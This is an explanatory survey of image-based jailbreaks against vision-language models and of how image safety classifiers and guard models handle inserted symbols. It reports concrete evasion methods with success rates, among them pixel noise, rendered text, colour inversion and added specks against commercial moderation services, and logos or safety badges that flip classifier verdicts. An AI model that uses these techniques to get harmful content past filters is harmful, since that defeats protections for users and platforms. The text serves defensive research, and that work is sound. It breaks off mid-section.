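# Defences against jailbreaks that use images, and whether image safety classifiers can detect inserted symbols

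## How can an image carry a harmful request, and where can a defence act?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. An attacker can put part or all of a harmful request in an image, and the model will sometimes answer it even though it would refuse the same request in text.

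Some defences inspect the image, for example with a safety classifier that labels it safe or unsafe, often with a category such as violence or nudity. Others screen the whole request, alter the model, or check its answer before the user receives it. An attacker can also add a symbol to the image, such as a certification mark or an official-looking badge, which may change the classifier's verdict even though the rest of the image is unchanged. Whether the classifier detects the symbol or is misled by it depends partly on how it converts the image into numbers.

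### From pixels to vectors

A model that accepts both images and text usually has three parts, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists as a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The joining mechanism converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the word vectors and the converted image vectors, called visual tokens, as one sequence.

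*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, converts an image into tokens. An image of 896 by 896 pixels is cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, making a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. The model averages neighbouring patches to reduce the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Each token corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, although the encoder has already mixed in information from elsewhere in the image. A small logo may therefore take up one or two of the 256 tokens.

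The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a similar pipeline, in which a small network merges every two-by-two group of image features into one token. In the first stage of training, Qwen updated only this merger, on about 67 billion tokens, and kept the encoder and the language model frozen. It trained all three together in later stages.

The best-known family of image encoders is CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL use versions of SigLIP, which is closely related to CLIP. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most Gemma 4 models use between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image, depending on the setting, but the 12-billion-parameter version has no separate image encoder and turns image patches into vectors with a single matrix multiplication. A defence that hardens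 the encoder has little to modify in such a model.

### Why safety training on text need not cover images

Text enters a language model as vectors from a fixed set, one for each entry in the vocabulary. Gemma 4's vocabulary has 262,000 entries. Visual tokens vary continuously, so their vectors can differ from those of every word. Safety training that consists mostly of written requests teaches the model to refuse when a request's vectors resemble those of the written examples, and the vectors of a request shown in an image may not.

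Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, compared how often models refuse requests given as words alone and as words with a picture. They used 972 samples from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set that holds each request in both forms. On four open models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 31.6 percentage points lower on average when a picture was included. Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell from 82% to 50%, and the older LLaVA's from 42% to under 1%. Two closed models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, also refused less. To check whether the picture simply made the requests vaguer, the team had the two closed models compare both forms, and they rated 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs as expressing the same intent.

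They then looked inside the open models. For each input they recorded the model's internal vector, *e*, at one layer. They took the average vector for harmful written requests that the model had refused and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction *d*. Moving a harmless input along it,

*e′ = e + m·d*,

makes the model refuse once *m* is large enough. The median of the smallest sufficient *m* over 20 harmless inputs served as the boundary of refusal. When the team pushed harmless image inputs by that distance, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. A push of the same size in the opposite direction, or at a right angle, produced refusals in at most 18% of cases.

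The refusal mechanism that the models learned from text still works when a picture is present, but harmful requests with pictures often fail to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the written requests lay beyond the refusal boundary, compared with only 43% of those with pictures. The evidence is stronger for a shared refusal direction than for a shared threshold, because the direction comes from text alone, whereas the team measured the distance to the boundary separately on image inputs.

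*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) offers a more general explanation, presenting evidence that no linear map can fully align image and text representations. Pictures and sentences contain different information, so two items that are alike in one medium may differ in the other, and a better connecting part cannot supply the missing information. The paper only hypothesises that this mismatch leads to model failures. The mismatch is compatible with a shared refusal direction, which requires only partial overlap between the representations.

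Models sometimes resist an attack better when it arrives as an image than as text. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions that the user never gave. For two kinds of injected instruction, all six models obeyed less often when the document was an image than when it was text. But a Qwen model followed another kind, which replaces the answer with a fixed phrase, in most of its responses to images. Safety training on text seems to carry over partly to images, to a degree that depends on the model and on what the image contains.

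### Four types of attack

Pixel noise changes pixel values in ways a person would hardly notice, computed to make the encoder produce different vectors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, point out that the attacker does not need access to the whole system. Developers often build on published encoders, and an error in the encoder affects every later component.

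Rendered text is a written request turned into pixels. A person can read it at a glance, but it gets past any check that receives only text. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, showed this with guard models, separate models that screen inputs or outputs against a written policy. Two text-only guards blocked 100 and 81 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but neither blocked any when the same words arrived as an image. A third guard, which accepts images, blocked 99 in both formats. The text-only guards also let through every harmless image. Poor judgement can't explain these results, because the text-only guards never received the pixels.

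A harmful meaning can also be implied. The written question and each element of the picture look innocent, but a scene, code or puzzle in the picture supplies the harmful meaning. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested four attacks of this type on six recent models. Success rates ranged from 4% to 98% when each attack had up to five tries. Riddles in images succeeded less often than riddles in words on all five models where the team compared them. Attacks of this type are hard for an image safety classifier to detect because the picture may contain nothing that its categories describe.

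Inserted symbols are logos, signs, badges or pieces of text added to an image to make it look safe or official. Researchers call them safety indicators when they suggest that the image is safe. They are meant to change how a classifier or model assesses the rest of the image and contain no request themselves, so they can accompany any of the other attacks. A badge with words on it differs from rendered text, as the term is used here, because its words are not the request.

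### Two settings that are easy to confuse

When an attacker sends an image to a vision-language model, the harm is in the model's written answer. The attacker chooses every pixel, and the image itself may look harmless. With an image generator, the attacker usually writes only the prompt, and a filter has to recognise harm in the picture the generator produces. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) calls these two kinds of system "any-to-text" and "any-to-vision" models. The first is built around a language model and the second around a diffusion model, which forms an image by removing noise step by step.

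A generator's operator can check the prompt, the finished image, or the intermediate stages of generation. *InGuard* (2026) cites the safety checker in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, as an example of a check on the finished image. This checker is a CLIP-based filter for sexual content. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *UnsafeBench* that image safety classifiers were less effective and less robust on AI-generated pictures, which differ from photographs in quality, style and layout.

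The best-known test of safety indicators involves text-to-image generators. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* that these symbols draw an image filter's attention away from sexual content and help the picture pass. This is direct evidence about filters, but it doesn't show whether a badge on an uploaded image would make a vision-language model answer a harmful question, because the model can answer or refuse without judging the image as a whole.

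### Where a defence can act

An uploaded image passes several points on its way to an answer, and a defence can sit at any of them.

| Point | What the defence does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Classifies it, cleans it, or transcribes the text in it | The incoming file |
| The encoder | Retrains it so that small pixel changes alter the vectors less | The encoder's weights |
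| A guard before the model | Screens the request and returns a verdict | Control of the traffic to the model |
| The model's internal state | Measures or shifts the vectors during processing | Access to the model's internals |
| The model's training | Teaches refusal with image examples | The weights and suitable data |
| The output | Screens, rewrites or withholds the answer | The answer, before the user receives it |

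Surveys divide the system differently. Liu and colleagues count four levels (input, encoder, generator and output), while Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, use three layers (perception, generation and parameters). For anyone choosing a defence, the column on access matters more than these labels. A company that rents a model over the internet can work only on the image, the guard and the output. With an open model, the company can change everything, but so can anyone who downloads a copy, and Zhang and colleagues note in *MMAligner* that such a person can remove an external guard. They also object to retraining because it usually needs large, carefully made datasets and can damage the model's ordinary abilities.

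What a defence can achieve at each point also depends on the type of attack. Cleaning an image may destroy pixel noise, but rendered text has to stay legible for the model to use it, and a cleaner that preserves ordinary writing will tend to preserve a written request too. When a request is only implied, its meaning may first become explicit in the model's answer, so screening the output has an advantage over checking the image. Of these defences, the image safety classifier is in the weakest position against inserted symbols, because the attacker is trying to change its classification.

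### How researchers measure success and cost

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer or, for a filter, the share of unsafe images that pass. Most current work uses other models to decide which answers are harmful. Azulay and colleagues had three models grade every response as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. They counted only full compliance and settled disagreements in favour of the lower grade. A more lenient rule would have given higher rates from the same responses. Some attacks fail because the model misreads the image rather than because it refuses, and the team warns that these attacks may grow stronger as models get better at interpreting images.

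Block rate is the share of inputs that the guard itself stops. A guard that blocks a request replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so evaluators can count blocks exactly and separately from the model's own refusals. Zhang and colleagues show why this separation is useful in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They tested two guards, one at a time, with the same model and sent harmful requests as images. With the image-reading guard, all 100 responses were refusals, and the guard produced 99 of them. With the text-only guard, 91 of 100 responses were refusals, but the guard produced none of them.

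Over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of harmless requests, also has more than one cause. In *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two models without a guard refused about 26% and 60% of harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones. An over-refusal rate therefore means little without the model's rate before a guard is added and a description of the harmless requests tested. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) shows that attackers can also deliberately cause false alarms in guards that accept images.

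Many classifiers return a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which an input counts as unsafe. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A guard can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably low. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) therefore reports AUROC together with the flag rate at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations. At that threshold, Llama Guard 3, a widely used text guard, failed to flag 321 of 344 harmful requests that the model answered or refused depending on how they were worded.

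Best-of-suite success is the share of harmful requests broken by at least one attack in a fixed set. Let *B* be the set of requests, and let *s*ₐ(*b*) be 1 if attack *a* breaks request *b* and 0 otherwise. Then

best-of-suite success = (1/|*B*|) · Σ_b maxₐ *s*ₐ(*b*).

Suppose that three attacks each succeed on 10 of the same 100 requests. Their average success rate is 10%, regardless of how much those successes overlap. But someone who can try all three attacks will succeed on 30% of the requests if no request falls to more than one attack, and on only 10% if all three succeed on the same requests.

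In *Blind, Not Weak*, best-of-suite success was about four times the average. Against the best single guard, eleven attacks had an average success rate of 17% to 20%, but at least one attack succeeded on 66% of requests for one model and 82% for the other. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened a defence that varies a request and takes a majority vote, the average fell from 23.5% to 22.0% while best-of-suite success rose from 81% to 83%. That rise is two requests in a test set of 100, too few to show that the stronger setting was worse, but an evaluator with only the average would have reported an improvement.

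## How do image safety classifiers decide, and how stable are their decisions?

Image safety classifiers differ mainly in how they define "unsafe". The definition can be a fixed list of labels, a few reference vectors to compare with the image, or a written policy that the operator supplies with the image. Its form limits what the classifier can report and how easily an operator can change the rules.

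### Classifiers with fixed labels

A fixed-label classifier learns from images that people have sorted into categories. NudeNet, a popular nudity detector, is a typical example. Qu and colleagues report that its developers trained an image network from scratch on 160,000 labelled pictures. The network turns a new picture into a vector, and its last layer turns that vector into a score for each label.

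This design takes little compute to run, but it cannot flag any category missing from its list. A detector trained only on sexual images cannot report self-harm or political extremism, however obvious. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) also object in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that every policy change requires retraining the classifier.

Commercial moderation services return labels or ratings for categories of content, whatever model they use. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) describes three of these services. Amazon Rekognition returns labels from a three-level hierarchy, each with a confidence score. Google Cloud's SafeSearch rates five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". OpenAI's omni-moderation returns one overall flag, plus a yes-or-no label and a score for each category.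 OpenAI says it built the service on GPT-4o, a general model that accepts images. Amazon and Google have not published enough to tell which design they use.

### Classifiers built on CLIP similarity

CLIP already gives images and captions comparable vectors, so a developer can build a classifier on top of it without training an image network. Q16, which looks for "morally negative" images, compares each image with two reference vectors, one for acceptable pictures and one for unacceptable ones. The reference vectors take the place of captions but do not correspond to any actual words, because training adjusts their numbers until they separate labelled examples. If *v* is the image's vector and *t*₊ and *t*₋ are the references, Q16 returns "unsafe" when

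cos(*v*, *t*₋) > cos(*v*, *t*₊),

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Stable Diffusion's CLIP-based safety checker covers 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude". Other classifiers drop the text side and learn a set of weights that convert *v* directly into a score, a method called linear probing.

A reference vector cannot represent a rule with an exception, such as "nudity is allowed in medical material". Q16 also returns only yes or no, without a category, and does not cover sexual content. Researchers therefore often run it alongside NudeNet and reject any picture that either one flags. Because the whole picture becomes a single vector, *v*, a logo added in one corner changes the same vector that is used to judge harm.

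### Guard models that read a policy

A guard model for images is usually a vision-language model that has been further trained on safety judgements and gives its verdict as text. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduced models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that return a safety rating, a category and a written rationale. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision screens both what users send to a vision-language model and what the model answers. *ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a version of the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 further trained to classify such content as safe or unsafe.

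Google's ShieldGemma 2 has 4 billion parameters and takes one picture and one policy at a time. The prompt asks whether the picture violates the policy and requires an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No". According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, operators should use the probability of each word instead of the written reply. *ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025) gives the score as

*p* = (e^(LL(Yes)/*T*) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/*T*) + e^(LL(No)/*T*) + 2α),

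where LL is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a word. With *T* = 1 and α = 0, *p* is simply the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A larger α pulls every score towards 0.5. The operator can then set a strict threshold for a children's site and a looser one elsewhere, which a bare "unsafe" would not allow.

ShieldGemma 2 comes with three policies, which cover sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content but not hate. Operators can write their own policies, but Google did not train the model on any others. According to the paper, the model's scope also excludes harm that arises when text laid over a picture changes its meaning, and conversations that mix pictures and text.

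A written policy can distinguish between uses of a symbol in different contexts. The supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* contains a policy that forbids hate-group symbols in a profile picture but allows a Nazi flag in a museum exhibit and a swastika in a Hindu, Buddhist or Jain setting. A classifier with a single "hate symbol" label would have to treat all of these alike.

However, guards do not necessarily follow the policy text they receive. In one of Piao and colleagues' examples, the policy explicitly allowed guns in museum exhibits, but QwenGuard, a guard from the LlavaGuard project, still marked a historical revolver in a museum display as unsafe. The team also notes that an operator can switch off a category in LlavaGuard or Llama Guard but cannot add one without retraining the guard.

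### How accurate are they?

The usual yardstick is UnsafeBench, the dataset of 10,146 images that Qu and colleagues assembled. About half are from the web and half are AI-generated. Three of the researchers labelled them using 11 categories from an OpenAI content policy and judged 4,048 to be unsafe. Scores on it are usually F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags):

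F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The labellers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so some of the errors counted against a classifier reflect disagreement about the correct label.

In the original test, GPT-4V did best overall with an F1 of 0.71. Scores for hateful images were much lower, with Q16 highest at 0.53 and GPT-4V at only 0.42. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Both classifiers missed the same 58 hateful images, including a tattooed swastika and a well-known antisemitic caricature. These are old models, but a weakness with hateful symbols matters for any attempt to use such classifiers to detect inserted symbols.

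Newer guards have improved less than one might expect. Piao and colleagues trained SafeGuard-VL first to describe the harmful parts of about 100,000 images, then with rewards for correct verdicts under a stated policy. It scored 72.2 out of 100 on UnsafeBench overall and 50.6 on its hate category. The team used only nine of the benchmark's 11 categories, so the overall score is not strictly comparable with GPT-4V's.

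Most of the much higher scores come from classifiers tested on data like their training data. Qu and colleagues trained a linear probe on most of UnsafeBench, and it scored 0.86 on the rest. It averaged 0.75 on five other datasets, but scored only 0.37 on one of them. QwenGuard scores 84.6 on the LlavaGuard project's own test and 43.6 on UnsafeBench.

The choice of policy also affects a classifier's score. For sexual content, ShieldGemma 2 scored 88.6 on Google's internal test, 72.9 on UnsafeBench in Piao and colleagues' evaluation, and 64.2 after Google relabelled the UnsafeBench images to match its own policy. Operators have to test a guard on their own images and rules to know how it will perform.

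*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a guard's verdict depends on the policy. Its benchmark has 2,000 cases built from 265 images, and nearly every image is allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. The policy shift score is based on pairs of cases with the same image but opposite correct answers, and a guard gets credit only if it judges both cases correctly. A guard that always gives the same verdict on an image scores 0, while random guessing would score about 25.

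| Model | F1 on UnsafeBench | F1 under changing policies | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 7.1 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | 47.3 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| QwenGuard (7B) | 43.6 | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL, second training stage only (7B) | 62.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 64.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not tested | 70.6 | 50.6 |

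All the existing guards in the table score well below chance on the last measure. They accept a policy as input but return the same verdict on most of these images regardless of the policy, so in practice they behave much like fixed-label classifiers. The two general models, which newer versions have since replaced, followed the policy more often. People averaged an F1 of 90 on the same benchmark.

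PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own guard, does better because of how they trained it. For a given image, let *s*⁺ be the guard's score for "unsafe" under a policy that forbids the image, and *s*⁻ its score under a policy that allows it. Training penalises the guard by

max(0, *m* − (*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)),

which falls to zero only when the forbidding policy produces a score at least *m* higher. Since the image is the same in both cases, the guard can lower the penalty only by using the policy text. Without this term, the F1 under changing policies fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

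Half of the test cases used policies from the same family as the training data, which helps PolicyShiftGuard. On the other half, which used unfamiliar policies, it had a lower F1 than Gemini 3 Flash (67.0 against 74.2) but still had a higher policy shift score. PolicyShiftGuard took 0.16 seconds per image, against about 6 seconds for Gemini.

### How easily does a verdict change?

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary images and still change its verdict when someone alters an image slightly. Qu and colleagues tested this by adding faint noise to images. Random noise had almost no effect. They then added noise that was no stronger but was computed from the classifier's own internals. The most effective method reversed almost all the correct verdicts of the five older classifiers, including those built on CLIP. LLaVA, an open vision-language model used as a classifier, kept 71% of its correct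 verdicts on web images and 59% on AI-generated ones.

That attack requires access to the classifier's internals, which customers of a commercial service do not have. In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues therefore tried a cruder attack on omni-moderation, Rekognition and SafeSearch. They applied seven ordinary image edits that were not designed for any particular service, and sent about 600,000 queries in total. Three of the edits are fixed: inverting the colours, removing them, and swapping the colour channels. The other four, two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise, vary in strength.

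The team counted an edit as successful only if the service had flagged the original image and then passed the edited one:

success rate = (images flagged at first and passed after the edit) / (images flagged at first).

An image that the service missed from the start does not count as a success, so the rates measure instability separately from ordinary mistakes. They therefore understate how much unsafe material gets through overall.

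All three services received the same 1,000 pornographic images. Rekognition and SafeSearch do not return a single yes or no, so the team set a rule for each. A Rekognition result counted as unsafe if it contained any moderation label, and a SafeSearch result counted as unsafe if at least one category was "likely" or "very likely".

| | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch | OpenAI omni-moderation |
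|---|---|---|---|
| Originals flagged, out of 1,000 | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Passed after colour inversion | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Passed after removal of colour | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Passed after swapping colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Passed after adding black and white specks | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

Colour inversion made Amazon's service pass about 423 of the 962 images it had flagged. An image counted as passed only if every label disappeared, so a strict threshold set by the researchers cannot explain the result. A person would still recognise the content of an inverted picture at once.

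The last row needs a qualification, because enough noise will hide any image's content. The team therefore measured how similar each edited image was to the original, using a standard index on which 1 means identical, and took the most heavily edited version that still scored at least 0.6. When they dropped this limit for OpenAI's service, every image it had flagged passed at some level of random noise, but some of those images may have been too damaged to matter.

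For other kinds of content, the team tested only omni-moderation, which is free to use. On sexual, violent and self-harm images from UnsafeBench, inverting the colours got 34.66% of the flagged images past the service, about four times the rate for the pornographic set, and removing the colour got 16.34% past. Averaged over all the edits, self-harm images were the easiest to get past the service and violent ones the hardest. Omni-moderation is therefore probably at its most stable on the pornographic set. The audit doesn't show whether the same is true of Amazon's and Google's classifiers.

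The team also submitted 11,605 images from Hateful Memes, a dataset in which the meaning often depends on a picture and its caption together. Omni-moderation flagged 1,337 of them, and 21.47% of those passed after colour inversion. These results do not measure how well the service detects hate, because OpenAI's documentation lists hate and harassment as text-only categories and the team sent each meme as an image. The flags must have come from other categories. A hateful symbol in a picture, such as a swastika, is outside the service's stated coverage, so passing it would not be a classification error. SafeSearch has no hate category either.

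The audit does not report how often an edit makes a service flag a harmless image, which an attacker may also want. The team also did not test open guards such as LlavaGuard or ShieldGemma 2, so the audit's rates do not apply to them.

### Harm that neither the image nor the text contains alone

Even a perfectly accurate and stable image classifier would miss some harmful requests. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a rooftop with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest that someone may be considering suicide.

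A classifier that receives only the image must give the rooftop photograph the same label whatever the user writes. It must therefore either allow the photograph with the suicidal message or block it with a question about roof repairs. More training data cannot solve this, because the image does not contain the information that separates the two cases. Adding a text classifier does not help if the system blocks a request only when at least one of the two classifiers flags it. Each correctly classifies its own input as safe, so the request goes through.

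A defence therefore has to judge the image and the text together. Palaskar and colleagues at Apple built a benchmark to test how well current models do this, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. It contains 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries. Human annotators rated each image, each text and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material includes, for example, a history question about a violent event.

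Models classified about 90% of image-text pairs correctly when the image, the text and their combination were all unsafe. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 55% when the image and text were safe separately but unsafe together. Guessing at random among three ratings would give 33%. The models also tended to rate a pair as unsafe whenever one part looked unsafe, even if the other part made it harmless.

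Poor recognition explains only some of these failures. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had rated both the image and the text correctly when it received them separately. Prompting models to examine the image, then the text, then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1 from 45.8 to 54.4 but left Gemini 2.5's at about 65. On a simpler version of the task with only two ratings, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an F1 of 74.6, compared with 91 for people. These are general models that the team prompted to act as classifiers, so the results do not show what a dedicated guard model could achieve.

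Cui and colleagues tested dedicated guards on images and texts that are harmless alone but harmful together. Their test set had 2,100 such pairs and a roughly equal number of safe ones. Some of the harmful pairs depend on cultural knowledge. For example, bringing chrysanthemums to a wedding is offensive where people associate the flower with mourning. OpenAI's moderation service accepts text and images together, but it flagged almost nothing, so its accuracy was about 50%, the same as calling every pair safe. Llama Guard 3 Vision reached about 52%. Guards need both the image and the text to detect this kind of harm, but having both does not ensure that they detect it.

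The team's own guard, ShieldVLM, writes an analysis before giving a verdict and a category. The analysis covers, in order, what the text and the image each convey, what could follow from the combination, and whether that breaks the rules. ShieldVLM was 89% accurate on statements that someone might post online, 91% on requests to a model, and 75% on exchanges that included the model's answer.

These figures are probably too optimistic for real use. Most of the unsafe statements came from a pipeline that generated the images with Stable Diffusion, while the safe statements used for training came from MS-COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. A model could learn to tell the two sources apart without learning what makes a combination harmful. When Cui and colleagues trained ShieldVLM to give only a verdict, with no reasoning, its average accuracy on combined harm fell only slightly, from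 85.0% to 84.2%, but on openly harmful content from other datasets it fell from 89.2% to 83.7%. They suspect that this version relied on superficial patterns in their data.

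## Can an image safety classifier detect an inserted symbol?

"Detecting" an inserted symbol can mean registering that it is there, giving the same verdict as without it, or taking its meaning into account. A classifier may do one of these but not another. For example, it can give the same verdict because it ignores a badge completely, or it can recognise the badge and be misled as a result. Current classifiers usually register a symbol that stands out, but they often change their verdict when someone has chosen the symbol to make them do so. There is little evidence that they interpret a symbol's meaning correctly.

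### Does the classifier register the symbol?

Most image safety classifiers have no category for a harmless-looking badge, so they cannot flag an added symbol of this kind even if it affects them. Researchers therefore have to examine the model's internals or check whether its classification of the image changes.

Chen and colleagues mapped the attention in InternVL2-2B, a small open vision-language model that they used as a filter for sexual images. The model's image encoder gives each patch of a picture an attention weight, which determines how much that patch contributes to a summary of the whole. When the picture contained a safety symbol, the weights shifted markedly towards it. The paper calls its maps Grad-CAM, a method that traces which parts of an image favoured a particular output. According to the appendix, however, the maps show only the average attention in the encoder's last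 layer, which does not depend on the filter's verdict. They are good evidence that the encoder registers the symbol, but they cannot show that the symbol made the filter pass the picture.

General models can often name a symbol as well. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, tested four models on logos that contain no writing and checked whether they reported any. All four read logos made only of text almost perfectly. For the logos without writing, OpenAI's o3 correctly reported no text in 47% of cases and LLaVA-1.6 in 34%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL in between. In many of the other cases, the models gave the brand's name as if it were printed in the picture, because they had learned which name goes with which symbol. Telling them to extract only visible text did not stop this, so a defence that asks a model to list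 the writing in an image may receive words that are not there.

Recognising a symbol also doesn't show that somebody added it. Ordinary pictures can contain symbols, such as sponsors' logos on footballers' shirts, agency marks on press photographs and warning signs on factory walls. A classifier that receives only the finished picture has no original to compare it with. A separate logo detector can outline every logo in the picture, but it would outline a sponsor's as readily as an attacker's. In AI-generated pictures, there is almost no distinction between an added symbol and an original one, because the generator draws the symbol together with everything else.

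### Does the verdict stay the same?

*SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024) reported the first broad test of logos against content moderation. It measured the accuracy of three CLIP-based hateful-meme classifiers on the Hateful Memes dataset, with up to four logos pasted onto each picture. Accuracy fell as the number of logos rose, and for two of the classifiers it approached 50%, which is no better than chance. These two came to label nearly every meme harmless, so the share of hateful memes they caught fell almost to zero.

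The team chose these logos from a bank of about 87,000 because they made the classifiers more likely to answer "harmless", but could see no clear connection between the logos and harmlessness. Logos drawn at random from the same bank had little effect, so an ordinary brand logo is unlikely to get a hateful meme past such a classifier. The danger comes from a minority of symbols. To find them, an attacker needs to be able to query a model, but doesn't need to know how it works inside.

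CLIP's training probably explains this. Captions on the web often repeat the words visible in a picture, and web pictures often contain branding. A model that learns to match pictures with captions can therefore learn to rely on writing and logos, even when they are irrelevant to the task.

The same group examined these associations further in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, ICCV 2025). They used "artifact" to mean three kinds of insertion: text that does not spell out the false answer, graphics containing text, and graphics without text. The five tasks, none of them a safety task, were to identify a person's gender, their age group, whether they were smiling, an aircraft's model, and the country where a photograph was taken.

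A pasted logo might cause an error simply by covering something important. To rule this out, the team also tested each picture with the same spot masked, and kept only pictures that the model still classified correctly. If *f* is the classifier, *c* the correct label and *c*\* the false label that the artifact favours, an attack succeeded when

*f*(picture with artifact) = *c*\* and *f*(picture with the same spot masked) = *c*.

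The success rate is the share of the remaining pictures that meet this condition. It reached 90% with single artifacts and came close to 100% with some combinations. Text had the strongest effect, and graphics without text had the weakest. CLIP was the most vulnerable model, while SigLIP and LLaVA were somewhat less vulnerable. Larger image encoders were more vulnerable to text, probably because they read it better. Training on a more carefully filtered dataset helped only slightly.

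Artifacts chosen for one model kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another. An operator therefore cannot rely on secrecy about which classifier it uses for protection, at least if the classifier uses an encoder of this family.

Inserted words may be less likely to mislead an image encoder that was trained without captions. *SwordBench* (2026) added semi-transparent words to photographs, such as "church" on a picture of a tractor. Some of these words sharply reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on CLIP and SigLIP, but they did not reduce that of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The paper suggests that DINOv2 never learned to treat text as a hint. However, the paper tested object recognition rather than safety filtering, and a safety filter that cannot use text would have trouble with memes whose harm lies in the words. Other researchers keep CLIP but switch off the parts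 that read text.

Newer and much more capable models can also change their verdicts, at least when they judge whether a picture is real. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and several open models to tell photographs from AI-generated images. They repeated the test after adding a logo that suggested the wrong answer to the images, and separately after adding two random words. The random-word test measures how much of the effect comes from adding anything at all.

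| Correct "fake" verdicts that changed to "real" | Random words | Photo agency's logo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GenImage dataset | 4.3% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4, Ivy-Fake dataset | 3.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GenImage dataset | 6.1% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Ivy-Fake dataset | 6.9% | 31.8% |

The gap between the columns is too large for covered pixels to explain. But the percentages include only fakes that the model had recognised beforehand. On GenImage, GPT-5.4 had recognised only 54% of the fakes and Sonnet 5 33%, so many of the verdicts that changed may have been close calls. The logo was also relevant to whether an image was real, because real press photographs carry agency logos, whereas a badge is irrelevant to whether a picture is sexual. The experiment shows that a logo can still change the verdicts of recent models, but not how often it would change a safety verdict.

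Three open models could answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning, and reasoning made them more vulnerable in 42 of 48 comparisons. In some responses, the models used the misleading text as evidence for their verdict. Model size had a less consistent effect. Among three versions of Qwen3.5, the two larger ones were more accurate on clean pictures. Logos made them call more real photographs fake than the smallest version did, but accept fewer fakes as real.

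### Do safety symbols help unsafe pictures pass a filter?

The most direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' experiment on text-to-image generators. They used 200 prompts, mostly for pornographic images, that had been reworded to pass a text filter, and InternVL2-2B as the image filter. The image filter blocked 82 of the 200 pictures (41.0%) without a safety symbol and 49 (24.5%) with one.

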